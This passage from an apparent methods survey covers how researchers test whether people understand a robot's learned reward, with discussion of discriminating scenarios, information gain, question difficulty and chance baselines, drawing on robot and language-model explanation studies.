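To help with this, half of the participants saw one to three alternative routes, with an account of what each would gain and lose. Their odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times those of the other participants (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Sukkerd and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that, when the proposed route was not the best one, a typical participant was right about 44% of the time without the alternatives and 75% with them. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

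This doesn't quite support Lee and colleagues' argument, based on the experiment, for adding demonstrations to the numbers. Both groups saw the robot's own route, and only the alternatives differed. The result is better evidence that people who know the numbers have trouble finding the alternatives.

Lee tested prediction directly, with 204 participants in three equal groups. One group received only the reward weights, as numbers and a bar graph. A second learned from demonstrations with tests, feedback and extra teaching, and the third received both. Participants who had received the weights could still see them on the screen during the final test.

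| Mean regret | Weights only | Demonstrations and tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Skateboard robot | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Overall | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The skateboard robot can pick up a board that lowers the penalty for each later move. To predict what it will do, a person has to judge whether the board is worth fetching, given how far away it is and how far the robot still has to go. People who had only the weights did far worse here, even though they had felt more confident before the test. They rated their understanding at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 for the group that had only demonstrations and tests.

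Planning may not explain the whole gap. The other groups had watched the robot and practised predicting it, while the weights-only group went straight from an information page to the test. Some of their mistakes may have come from not knowing how the task worked, and one participant asked for an example puzzle with the best moves. The group that received both kinds of teaching gives better evidence about planning, because its members had practised and could also see the correct weights. Their mean regret was still 0.22, hardly below that of the people who had practised without the weights. False beliefs about the weights can't explain much of that regret, unless participants ignored the weights they were shown.

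Lee also cites an experiment by Sanneman and Shah that found the opposite, with people learning more from being told the weights than from seeing demonstrations. Sanneman and Shah chose the demonstrations with a method that picks the moments when the robot's choice matters most, and they included no tests or feedback. Lee suspects that the best method depends on the task, and that numbers alone become less adequate as tasks get more complex. The larger gap for the skateboard robot fits this, but two tasks are not many to generalise from.

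### Telling planning errors from false beliefs

A researcher can check for planning errors by asking about the same trade-off in a form that needs no planning. After a participant has drawn a route on the map, the researcher lists the totals for two routes, such as "5 steps and one mud cell" and "9 steps and no mud", and asks which the robot would take. Someone who draws the wrong route but chooses correctly from the list probably has the right belief about the reward and planned badly. Someone who makes the same mistake both times probably has the wrong belief. Someone who draws the right route but chooses wrongly from the list may have drawn it using a rule about how the map looks. The lists should come last, since they remind people what the reward counts.

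A researcher can also learn from the pattern of wrong answers by checking whether a single penalty would explain all of a person's routes. Someone who draws a four-step detour around one mud cell and a six-step detour around another could believe that the penalty is 6 or more. But if they draw a six-step detour around one mud cell and a route through another that two extra steps would have avoided, no single penalty fits both answers. They either slipped somewhere or aren't using a penalty. A route that wastes steps without avoiding any mud is also a slip, if the person knows that each step reduces the reward.

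Consistent mistakes can still come from poor planning. Someone who never looks for a way around the mud will always draw the direct route, as would someone who believed the reward had no penalty for mud. The first person may choose the detour when they see it in a list of routes.

Researchers can also give a separate group the correct weights, some practice with the task and the same test. This group's error rate on each question roughly measures how hard the planning is. If they usually get a question right and people who learned only from demonstrations usually get it wrong, the errors are more likely to come from false beliefs about the reward than from difficulty planning. If both groups do badly, their answers reveal little about either group's beliefs.

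## Which test scenarios separate competing objectives?

A person's prediction can show which objective they think the robot has only if the objectives they might attribute to it lead to different behaviour. A situation where this happens is a *discriminating scenario*. Many situations are not discriminating. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a self-driving car on an empty highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger can predict this correctly with almost any belief about that trade-off.

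Before looking for discriminating scenarios, a researcher needs a list of the objectives to separate.

### Where competing objectives come from

The list should include the objective that the robot's teacher intended, because the teacher may well assume the robot learned it. If the delivery robot's owner wanted a mud penalty of 5 and the robot learned 3, the test should include a detour that a robot would take with a penalty of 5 but not 3.

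A robot can also learn a reward tied to an incidental detail of its training. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to pack for an art class by putting a paintbrush in a bag. The person means "pack art supplies", but the robot may learn "pack paintbrush", which fits the demonstration just as well. The paper's method uses a language model to infer the person's intent by comparing the demonstrations with behaviour the person didn't prefer. When new objects appear, the model uses that intent to determine which ones the robot should treat like the paintbrush. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name.

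Amin and colleagues wanted to improve the robot's generalisation and didn't test people's predictions, but their examples make good test material. A robot that goes by appearance might pack a dish scrubber, because it looks like a paintbrush. Modelling clay counts as an art supply but not as a painting supply. A person who has watched the robot pack a paintbrush might therefore hold any of these beliefs:

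| Object on the table | Packs only paintbrushes | Packs what looks like a paintbrush | Packs painting supplies | Packs art supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paintbrush | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| dish scrubber | no | yes | no | no |
| watercolours | no | no | yes | yes |
| modelling clay | no | no | no | yes |

The researcher can find out which belief a person holds by putting all four objects on the table and asking which ones the robot will pack, because each belief leads to a different answer. Asking only about the paintbrush would not distinguish between the beliefs.

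These beliefs differ in what the reward counts, whereas people in the delivery experiments already knew the features and only had to work out the weights. Amin and colleagues warn that a reward learned from paintbrushes may give modelling clay an arbitrary value, so the researcher can't deduce the answer key from the label "pack paintbrush" and has to check what the robot does with the clay.

Another of their examples is a robot that learns to "avoid laptops" from someone who wanted it to keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects. A researcher could separate these objectives by having the robot carry a book past a laptop, since only a robot that avoids laptops would go around it. Carrying coffee past a phone would also separate them, since only a robot with the intended objective would go around the phone.

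The remaining competing objectives reflect mistakes that users tend to make. Huang and colleagues found that when participants had seen the car use one strategy in a type of situation, but never the opposite strategy, they tended to think it would always use the first. For example, they might have seen it merge ahead of another car but never behind one. In Lee's later experiment, some participants mistook a penalty for a reward. A researcher can look for more mistakes in a small pilot by having people draw routes and working out which reward would make each wrong route the best one.

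### Four beliefs about mud

Suppose a person is equally likely to hold any of four beliefs about the delivery robot. The first, which is correct, is that the mud penalty is 3. The second is that it is 5, as the owner intended. (The owner's penalty was 6 in the earlier example, but here that would tie with one of the detours below.) The third is that the robot never enters mud, because the person has only seen it take detours. The fourth is that the robot ignores mud and always takes the shortest route.

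The researcher can place one mud cell on the direct route and choose whether going around it adds two, four or six steps. The beliefs lead to these predictions:

| Belief about mud | 2 extra steps | 4 extra steps | 6 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| penalty of 3 (correct) | around | through | through |
| penalty of 5 | around | around | through |
| never entered | around | around | around |
| ignored | through | through | through |
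| *Expected information* | *0.81 bits* | *1 bit* | *0.81 bits* |

The last row shows how much the researcher can expect to learn from the answer. One *bit* is the information gained when the number of equally likely possibilities halves, so identifying one belief out of four takes two bits. The four-step detour splits the beliefs evenly, so either answer leaves two beliefs and gives the researcher one bit.

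With the two-step detour, the answer "through" would identify the belief completely and be worth two bits, but only one person in four would give it. The other three would answer "around", which rules out a single belief and is worth only 0.42 bits. The average is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42 = 0.81 bits

The six-step detour has the same value, because it also separates one belief from the other three.

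The four-step detour is the best single question, but it can't confirm that someone has the right penalty, since a person who thinks the robot ignores mud also answers "through". Adding the two-step detour solves this, because only someone with the correct belief answers "around" for two steps and "through" for four. With two and six steps, a person who thinks the penalty is 5 gives the same answers as someone who knows it is 3. With four and six steps, a person who thinks the robot ignores mud gives the same answers as someone who knows the penalty is 3.

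All three pairs provide 1.5 bits, so they are equally good at sorting people among the four beliefs. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether people have the right belief should use detours of two and four steps, because the robot changes its behaviour between those two lengths.

To find out which of the four beliefs a person holds, the researcher can ask about all three detours, or ask about the four-step detour first and choose the second question based on the answer. If the person answers "through", the two-step detour separates the remaining beliefs, and if they answer "around", the six-step detour does. The second method takes only two questions, but people may get different questions, so the researcher can't simply compare how many they got right.

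### Expected information gain

The same calculation works for any list of beliefs and any set of possible answers. The researcher's uncertainty about a person's belief is the *entropy*

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each belief. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. If everyone answers according to their belief, the gain equals the entropy of the answers, so the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to guess in advance.

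People also make slips, which reduce the information gained. If people give the opposite of their intended answer 10% of the time, the four-step question falls from 1 bit to 0.53 and the two-step question from 0.81 to 0.41. On a crowded map where people slip 30% of the time, the four-step question yields only 0.12 bits, so a researcher would learn more from the two-step question on a simple map.

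The information gain also depends on what people have already seen. People who have seen the robot take a two-step detour have good reason to reject the belief that it ignores mud. The other three beliefs all predict "around" for a two-step detour, so that question now gives no information, while the four-step and six-step questions give 0.92 bits each.

Statisticians use expected information gain to plan experiments, including ones that discriminate between rival models. These models often contain unknown numbers. For example, a person might believe that the robot loses reward for every mud cell it enters, or only once, when the package first gets dirty. If this person has seen the robot take a two-step detour around one mud cell but not a four-step one, the penalty could be anything between 2 and 4 under either model.

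A scenario with two mud cells and a four-step detour will separate these models, which more questions about single mud cells won't do. If the penalty applies to each cell, the total penalty for crossing is between 4 and 8, so the robot goes around. If it applies once, the total is between 2 and 4, so the robot goes through. The predictions differ for any penalty between 2 and 4. A six-step detour is a worse test because people who believe in a penalty of 2.5 per cell would answer "through", just like people who believe in a single penalty.

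### Sampling varied situations

It is easy to design a few detours by hand, but Huang and colleagues had 21,216 highway situations to choose from. Each had three lanes and one other car, and the situations differed in the other car's position and speed and in whether the self-driving car had to merge right or drive on. In most of them the cars had no reason to interact. The informative ones fell into three classes:

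- **merging**, where the car can speed up and merge ahead of the other car or slow down and merge behind it
- **braking**, where it can stay behind the car in front or change lanes to pass
- **tailgating**, where it can change lanes to let the car behind it pass or speed up to keep a safe distance

Huang and colleagues drew situations at random and kept those where the car could take a wide variety of trajectories, a method called *rejection sampling*. From these they picked six tests, one for each of the two strategies in each class. Each test offered four trajectories, two following each strategy. The wrong trajectories had to score below a set level on the car's own reward, which kept them from looking too similar to the right one.

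Because of this balance, a person who thinks the car always merges ahead will expect the wrong strategy in one of the two merging tests. Two of the options follow the right strategy, so to choose between them the person also has to know, for example, how much room the car leaves when it merges.

This method needs no list of competing objectives, which helps when nobody knows what people believe the robot's objective is. But varied trajectories don't guarantee that any wrong option matches a belief people hold. Offering a trajectory that nobody would expect makes the test easier without making it more informative.

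### Where two policies disagree

A researcher with a particular rival objective in mind can look for situations in which it would make the robot act differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, call a state a *disagreement state* if two agents would choose different actions there. Their program finds such states in a simulator:

1. It runs the first agent and checks at every state which action the second agent would choose.
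2. When the actions differ, it lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps and records where it ends up.
3. It goes back to the disagreement state and continues with the first agent.
4. After several runs, it swaps the two agents, because each reaches states that the other doesn't.
5. It ranks the disagreements by importance and shows the user the top five, leaving out those that overlap too much.

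Amitai and Amir built this program to help people choose between agents, such as two self-driving cars on the market. In their experiments, people identified the better agent more reliably with it than with an earlier method that summarised each agent separately. To adapt the program for a prediction test, a researcher could compare the robot's policy with the best policy under the rival reward, then ask people what the robot will do in the states where the two policies differ.

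The ranking would have to change, though, because a disagreement currently counts as important if both agents agree that one of them ended up somewhere better. Amitai and Amir rank disagreements because many are trivial, as when one car overtakes on the left, the other on the right, and both end up in the same place. They add up both agents' 0-to-1 valuations of each final state and take the difference between the two totals.

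Competing objectives can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a cautious car merges behind another car, and values being behind at 0.9 and being ahead at 0.5. A hurried car merges ahead, and values being ahead at 0.9 and being behind at 0.5. The two cars' values add up to 1.4 for each position, so their disagreement has an importance of zero, even though it is the disagreement a researcher needs to tell caution from hurry.

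In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) address this by separating differences in preference from differences in ability. They attribute a disagreement to preference if both agents are confident in their choices, value the starting state about equally, and are about equally satisfied with their own outcomes. The two cars meet the last condition, because each values its own position at 0.9. If one car were much less satisfied with where it ended up, Gajcin and colleagues would attribute the disagreement to worse driving. A prediction test needs this distinction too, because a rival policy that enters mud through bad planning doesn't show what its reward would lead a competent robot to do.

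The confidence condition can reject questions that separate two objectives well. Gajcin and colleagues calculate confidence with the *softmax* function, which gives each action a share proportional to e raised to the power of its value, and they suggest requiring the top share to average at least 0.8 across the two agents. At the four-step detour, a robot with a mud penalty of 3 prefers going through the mud by one point, and a robot with a penalty of 5 prefers going around it by one point. If these are the only two actions, the top share is e / (e + 1) = 0.73 for both robots, so the method discards the question even though it separates them. If all the weights were ten times as large, both robots would behave the same as before, but the top share would be above 0.99 and the method would keep the question. A researcher should therefore fix the scale of the weights before choosing a threshold.

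### A driver's test

Comparing policies two at a time becomes laborious when there are many possible rewards. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) looked for one short test that would work for all those rewards. The test, which the paper compares to a driver's test, would let a human check whether a robot's behaviour is optimal under the human's reward function.

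Each question asks which of two trajectories the robot prefers, so the right answer restricts the robot's weights to a half-space, just as a demonstration does. Brown and colleagues collect the restrictions that together guarantee alignment and drop any that follow from the others. Two questions were enough in one grid world where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding water. The first tested whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to continuing to wander over land, and the second tested whether it preferred crossing land to crossing water.

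Sometimes the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state. Brown and colleagues compared three ways to choose these states:

- The first picks states where the best action is much better than the average action. It asked many redundant questions, because different states often matter for the same reason.
- The second finds trajectories that would teach the reward efficiently and asks for an action at each state along them. It was the most accurate of the three and needed fewer questions than the first.
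- The third picks one state for each restriction that doesn't follow from the others. It needed the fewest questions, but passed more misaligned robots than the second.

None of them can guarantee alignment, since a robot that gives the right action once might choose a different one the next time.

Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulation in which they had to infer the tester's reward from preferences between trajectories. When a simulated human supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a first pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

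These tests examine robots, but a researcher can also test a person by asking which of two routes the robot would prefer and checking the answer against the robot's learned reward. For maps with one mud cell, the researcher should ask whether the robot would rather cross the mud or walk two extra steps, and then ask the same about four extra steps. Two and four were therefore the right pair for the table. A question about six is redundant because anyone who reasons from a penalty and thinks the robot would cross the mud to avoid four extra steps must also think it would do so to avoid six.

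Some redundant questions are useful when testing people, however. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always chooses what is best under some reward, but a person may slip or use a rule that matches no reward. Inconsistent answers to redundant questions can reveal this. Slips also make a two-question test too strict. If people slip on 10% of questions, someone with the right belief has only an 81% chance of getting both right, so the researcher should ask about each trade-off several times on maps that look different.

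Brown and colleagues also assume that the tester and the robot share the same features. This assumption fails when a person thinks the robot packs art supplies but it only recognises paintbrushes. Their most striking result is a proof that two questions can verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments, provided that the tester can design the environments and see the robot's whole policy in each. This result carries over least to testing people, because a person can't write down what a robot would do in every state of even a modest grid.

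### Predicting how hard a question will be

Lee and colleagues designed a measure of difficulty for people that depends on how much the set of reward weights a person may currently believe the robot has overlaps with the set that leads to the right answer.

To calculate the second set, their program compares the robot's best route with routes that differ by one action. It also samples weights that the person may think the robot uses, plans a route with each, and adds the restrictions that come from comparing those routes with the robot's. It then measures the overlap between the two sets and calculates difficulty as 1 divided by the overlap.

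In the example with four beliefs, the right answer for the two-step detour is "around". Three of the four beliefs lead to it, so the overlap is 0.75 and the difficulty is 1.33. Only two beliefs lead to the right answer for the four-step detour, so its difficulty is 2. The six-step detour again has a difficulty of 1.33.

An earlier version of the measure depended only on how many weights lead to the right answer, not on the person's beliefs. The six-step detour is a hard question for someone who has only seen the robot avoid mud and has concluded that it always will, but this version rates it as easy because any mud penalty below 6 gives the right answer.

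A harder question isn't always more informative. If a question has two possible answers and only one belief in ten leads to the right one, the expected gain is 0.47 bits, the same as if nine in ten did. A right answer would rule out nine in ten beliefs, but hardly anyone gives it. A hard question can still be informative when people draw routes, because different wrong beliefs may lead to different wrong routes.

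Lee and colleagues tested the measure in their 2022 experiment. They excluded 4 of the 216 participants, who had done far worse than the rest. Each participant learned about the delivery robot, the skateboard robot and a robot that crosses two kinds of tile with different penalties.

Abstract shapes and colours represented the mud and other objects, so participants couldn't rely on their own ideas about those objects. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations of each robot, then drew its route in six new situations and rated their confidence each time.

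To choose these situations, Lee and colleagues calculated the overlap for every possible situation, assuming that people who had watched the demonstrations would know only which features were penalties and which were rewards. They sorted the situations into five groups by overlap and took two tests from each of the easiest, middle and hardest groups.

People answered 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium tests and 40% of hard tests correctly, and the differences between these rates were all statistically significant. People were also less confident on harder tests (a rank correlation of −0.36). The measure therefore predicted which questions people would get wrong, although it assumed everyone had the same beliefs. It is less clear why they got them wrong, because the harder situations may also have required more planning. No group received the correct weights, so the study can't show how much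 of the difficulty came from planning.

### When the choice of tests picks the winner

The experiment also compared ways of choosing demonstrations. The standard method assumes that people compare the robot's route with routes that differ by one action. The new method estimates what people expect the robot to do and picks demonstrations that differ strongly from that expectation. Half the participants in each group learned about the features gradually, which made no significant difference.

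| Optimal routes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 90% | 83% |
| Hard tests | 37% | 44% |

The standard method did better on easy tests (p = 0.002) and the new one on hard tests (p = 0.048). Across all the tests, the methods did not differ significantly. In theory, the demonstrations from both methods narrowed down the weights equally well.

The mix of tests determines which method scores higher overall, because each leads by seven percentage points on one kind of test. With four easy tests and two hard ones, the standard method would score 72% and the new one 70%, but with two easy tests and four hard ones, the new method would score 57% and the standard one 55%. A researcher could reach either conclusion from the same participants without misreporting anything.

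Lee later analysed the robots separately and found that the reversal was significant only for the skateboard robot, where the gaps were much larger. The new method led by 49% to 27% on hard tests and trailed by 59% to 77% on easy ones. The result therefore depended on the choice of robot as well as the choice of situations, and a study using only the other two robots might have found no reversal.

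### What a hard test can't estimate

Scenarios that separate competing objectives are often rare in everyday use. If a researcher tests people only on these scenarios, the score doesn't estimate how often they would correctly predict the robot's behaviour in daily life.

Suppose that 90% of the delivery robot's trips are easy to predict, 8% are of medium difficulty and 2% are hard. With the success rates from the 2022 experiment, people would predict

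0.90 × 86% + 0.08 × 71% + 0.02 × 40% = 84%

of its trips correctly. An equal mix of easy, medium and hard tests would give 66%, and a test with only hard questions would give 40%. All three figures describe the same people.

Drawing test situations at random from everyday trips would give an unbiased estimate of how accurately people predict the robot on those trips, but reveal little about what they believe its objective is. With these proportions, a random six-question test has an 89% chance of containing no hard situation. Someone could get a perfect score and still be surprised the first time the robot faces a difficult trade-off, which is when its owner most needs to predict what it will do.

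It's better to test each level of difficulty separately, report the results for each, and weight them by how often situations at that level occur. This only works if the test includes easy situations and the researcher knows how common each level is. The experiment by Lee and colleagues doesn't show how common each level is in practice, because it sampled from every possible map rather than from the situations a robot meets in use. It also skipped two of the five difficulty groups.

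The purpose of the test also affects how hard it should be. Lee, in *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations*, recommends questions that are neither too easy nor too hard when testing is part of teaching, and notes that the language app Duolingo aims for questions a user has an 81% chance of getting right. If such a question has two possible answers and all errors come from false beliefs, the answer gives an average of 0.70 bits of information about what the user believes, compared with 1 bit for a question that half the users would get right. A researcher who wants to find out what people believe therefore learns more from the harder question, though a learner may prefer the easier one.

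Researchers who use a pilot to find hard questions should run the main test with new participants. Some questions will look hard only because the pilot group happened to do badly on them, and the next group will probably score higher on those questions even if it understands the robot no better. Researchers comparing teaching methods should also fix the mix of easy and hard questions before seeing any results, because changing it afterwards could change which method scores best.

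## What score could someone get without understanding?

People scored 40% on the hard tests by Lee and colleagues. To judge whether that is a good result, we need to know what someone could score without understanding the reward. Every prediction score needs a baseline like this, and some baselines are much harder to beat than others.

### Guessing rates

The easiest baseline to beat is the *guessing rate*, the share of answers that a person choosing at random would get right. Huang and colleagues asked six questions with four options each, so the guessing rate was 25%, or an average of 1.5 right answers.

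Some guessers will do much better by luck. If a person has probability p of being right on each question, and the answers are independent, the chance of exactly k right answers out of n is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. For six questions and p = 0.25, the chances of four, five and six right answers add up to 3.8%. A researcher might conclude that someone with four right answers almost certainly knows something about the car.

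Someone who gets four or more answers right may still know very little. Two of the four options follow each driving strategy, so a person who knows only which strategy the car will use has to guess between two. Their chance of getting four or more right is 34%.

| Right answers out of six | Guesses among all four | Knows only the strategy | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 3.8% | 34% | 90% |
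| 5 or more | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| all 6 | 0.02% | 1.6% | 26% |

On this balanced test, a person who expects the car to always use the same strategy in a given type of situation scores the same on average as someone guessing at random. They expect the wrong strategy in three questions and guess between two options in the other three, so they average 1.5 right answers and can never get more than three.

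People can also rule out options that look absurd, such as a car swerving across the road for no reason. If they can rule out one of four options this way, the expected score from guessing rises from 25% to 33%.

The scoring rule changes the baseline too. Under the confidence score that Huang and colleagues used, a random guesser who rates their confidence at 4 would average −2 points per question, while someone who knows only the strategy would average zero at any confidence. A group average of zero is therefore better than random guessing.

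Random guessing is a poor baseline when people are asked to draw the delivery robot's route, because people don't choose moves at random. Many would start with the shortest path, which is often the robot's best route because there may be no mud in the way or the detour may be too long. When the single mud cell lies three steps from the start, twelve seven-step routes around it tie for best. Someone who picked each of seven moves at random from four directions would draw one of them 0.07% of the time. Compared with that rate, a score of 40% can look far more impressive than it is.

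### Common answers and simple rules

Some answers are right much more often than others. If the delivery robot moves forward from 70% of the cells in a single-action test, someone who always answers "forward" scores 70%, while someone who picks randomly among four directions scores 25% on average. Researchers call the score from always giving the most common answer the *majority baseline*.

Lage and colleagues chose test states in which the agent took each action about equally often, which limited the score someone could get by always naming the most common action. Participants predicted either moves in a grid world, where random guessing would score 20% on average, or treatments for a simulated HIV patient, where it would score 25%. Nine questions can't divide evenly among four treatments, so always naming the most common treatment would score at least 33%.

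*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) used random states instead. Participants taught a robot to navigate to goals on a grid, then predicted its next action from five states. They also predicted, for five starting states, whether it would end up at its preferred goal, the other goal or neither. Guessing at random would get a third of the goal questions right on average. But if a robot reached its preferred goal from four states in five, a participant who always named that goal would average four out of five right.

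A *heuristic baseline* is the score that a specified surface heuristic, such as "the robot always avoids mud", would get on the same test. Suppose every test map has one mud cell, and going around it adds two steps on 80% of the maps and four steps on the other 20%. The robot makes the two-step detour but crosses the mud when the detour is four steps, so the heuristic scores 80%. If the test had equal numbers of the two kinds of map, the same heuristic would score 50%.

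Balancing the answers doesn't defeat every rule, however. Here are three rules on four kinds of map:

| Mud cells and detour | Robot goes | "Avoids mud" | "Takes the shortest path" | "Adds at most two steps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell, 2 steps | around | right | wrong | right |
| 1 cell, 4 steps | through | wrong | right | right |
| 2 cells, 4 steps | around | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 cells, 8 steps | through | wrong | right | right |
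| *Score with equal numbers* | | *50%* | *50%* | *75%* |

The researcher could hold all three rules to 50% by using only the maps with two mud cells, but then another rule, "adds at most four steps", would score 100%. Some rule will always fit a finite test, so the practical solution is to list the rules people are likely to use, calculate what each would score before running the test, and compare participants' scores with the highest of these.

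### Simulated copying

Copying means predicting that the robot will do what it did in the most similar example. Its score is harder to work out by hand because it depends on what counts as similar. Lage and colleagues wrote a program that copies and compared it with one that infers a reward from the same demonstrations and uses that reward to plan.

In the HIV task, they gave both programs demonstrations chosen to help with inferring the reward. The programs then predicted the agent's treatments with these accuracies:

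| Program | All states not demonstrated | Nine test states |
|---|---|---|
| Copies similar examples | 76% | 33% |
| Infers the reward | 91% | 78% |

On the full set of states, a person who scored 76% might have understood the reward imperfectly or might only have been copying. The nine test states distinguish these possibilities much better. Lage and colleagues intended this, because they wanted each program to do well only with demonstrations chosen for it.

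The choice of demonstrations affects the copying baseline as much as the choice of test states does. On the same nine grid-world questions, the copying program scored 11%, worse than random guessing, after demonstrations chosen for inferring the reward, and 78% after demonstrations chosen for copying. Researchers therefore have to recalculate the baseline for each set of demonstrations.

A person might also copy better than the program, by noticing a similarity that the program can't represent. In the grid world, Lage and colleagues had to give the copying program the colours of neighbouring tiles, which people can simply see. The program's score is therefore an estimate of what copying can achieve, and a person who copies might score higher.

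### People who haven't seen the robot

A *no-exposure* group takes the same test without seeing any demonstrations. Its members know the rules of the task and which features the reward includes, but not how much weight each feature has. Their score reflects all the assumptions and habits people bring to the test, such as ruling out silly options, preferring short routes and assuming that robots avoid mess, so it is a better baseline than any single rule the researcher thinks of.

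Huang and colleagues compared their teaching methods with a "random" control condition, but participants in that condition still watched eight demonstrations of the car in randomly chosen situations. The comparison can show whether selected demonstrations teach better than randomly chosen ones, but not how much people would have got right without seeing any.

Demonstrations can lower the score. In the same study, people who had seen only the opposite strategy in a type of situation did worse than people who had seen neither. So if a group that has watched a robot scores the same as people who haven't, it may have learned something true about some situations and something false about others.

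Researchers can instead test the same people before and after showing them an explanation. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict a language model's answers to yes/no follow-up questions, first without the model's explanation of its reasoning and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 15 more right answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Without the earlier test, the explanations might have looked modestly successful, because 63.4% is above the 50% expected from coin flips.

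The volunteers also had a basis for guessing in the first phase, because they had already seen the model's answer to a related question and could predict that it would give the same answer again. Someone who always did this would score the share of follow-up questions on which the model's answer stays the same. Robot researchers can calculate the same baseline for pairs of maps that differ in one respect.

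One type of question added a false or altered assumption to the original question, such as asking whether the president would visit Berlin if France had a president instead of a king. Only 36% of the volunteers' first predictions on these questions were right. A score that far below 50% suggests that people shared a wrong expectation, so someone without understanding can score worse than they would by guessing.

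People tested twice may improve because they have practised or have had longer to think about the questions. A second group that takes the test twice, without demonstrations or explanations in between, would show how much of the gain comes from practice.

People may also predict that the robot will do what they would do themselves. To measure this baseline, a researcher can ask people who haven't seen the robot what route they would take, then score their answers as if they were predictions. Suppose the delivery robot's owner has a mud penalty of 6 in mind, and the test uses detours of two, four and eight steps around one mud cell. The owner would take the two- and four-step detours but cross the mud to avoid the eight-step one. The robot, with its penalty of 3, takes only the two-step detour. An owner who assumes that the robot shares their priorities therefore predicts two of the three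 routes correctly and scores 67%.

This baseline matters most when the participant taught the robot, as in the 2024 grid study. If teaching usually succeeds, a participant who assumes the robot learned what they meant to teach will usually be right.

### Correcting for chance

Researchers can adjust a score for its baseline with the formula

corrected score = (a − g) / (1 − g)

where a is the share of right answers and g is the baseline. A person at the baseline gets 0 and a person who answers everything correctly gets 1. The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. If they know a share k of the answers and guess the rest, then a = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives the corrected score.

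Someone who gets 70% right on the four-option driving test has a corrected score of 0.6 if g is the guessing rate, 25%, but 0.4 if g is 50%, the baseline for someone who knows only the strategy. The quality of the correction depends on the choice of baseline, so readers need to see the raw score too.

Corrected scores also become unstable when the baseline is high. If a simple rule scores 90% on a 20-question test, one more right answer raises a participant's corrected score by 0.5.

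A bigger problem is that correcting for a simple rule as if it were random guessing can hide what people know. Suppose the robot takes a short detour around mud on eight maps and crosses the mud on two where the detour is long. The rule "it always avoids mud" then scores 80%. One person follows the rule and misses both long-detour maps. Another gets those two right but misses two of the short-detour maps through careless counting. Both score 80%, which becomes zero after subtracting the rule's score, but only the second person has shown that they know the robot sometimes crosses mud. Reporting results separately for the maps where the rule fails is more informative than subtracting the rule's average from each person's overall score.

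With a no-exposure score as the baseline, the same formula gives the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained four percentage points on questions with altered assumptions, where they started at 36%, and four points on questions that replaced a key word, where they started at 76%. Relative to the room for improvement, those gains are 0.06 and 0.17. The choice between raw and relative gains can therefore make a large difference to the comparison, although each gain here is only four answers out of 100, so the ranking means little.

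### Language models and the no-explanation baseline

The same problem arises in research on explanations of language models, because a capable predictor can often anticipate a model's answer without any explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), one language model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model then predicts how the first will answer a related question. The paper introduces a measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, that counts only how much the explanation improves prediction over a no-explanation baseline. The explanations improved prediction for every model tested.

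*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found otherwise on a different set of tasks. Five language models predicted another model's behaviour from a transcript, with and without that model's explanation. The ordinary explanations did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation can therefore look useful or harmful depending on how much the predictor could already work out, so robot researchers have reason to report no-exposure scores separately for experts and novices.

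The baseline can also include examples. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), two stand-in models learn to imitate a third from the same training set, but only one also receives explanations. The difference in their accuracy measures what the explanations add to the examples. Similarly, two groups in Lee's experiment with the delivery and skateboard robots learned from demonstrations, but only one of them also received the reward weights.

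Even a gain over the no-explanation baseline may not come from learning about the particular model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict other models' answers to questions about short passages, using 1,204 pairs of questions. When the predictor could read the step-by-step reasoning of one model, Llama, the share of Llama's answers it predicted exactly rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning also improved its predictions of two other models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage or the task, which would help in predicting any competent model.

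Robot researchers could use this control too. One group would watch the delivery robot, and another would watch a robot with a different mud penalty. Both groups would then predict the delivery robot's route. If they scored equally well on maps where the two robots behave differently, people would have learned from the demonstrations how grid routes work rather than what this robot's reward is.

The clearest warning about using language models in place of human participants comes from Poché and colleagues, whose models often predicted a text classifier well without any examples or explanations. Adding explanations changed few predictions. On one set of three professions, two explanation methods earned the same average score of 0.712, although one described dentists by words such as "teeth" and the other by words such as "professor". Differences between explanation methods were clearest on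 tasks that were hard to solve directly, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly solved the classification task themselves rather than using the explanations, though they say their results don't prove it.

Hiding the class names, so that the stand-in has to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", can fail to fix this. Poché and colleagues found that a useless explanation, which only linked "Class 0" to the word "surgeon", beat every real method they tested, because it let the stand-in go back to solving the task.

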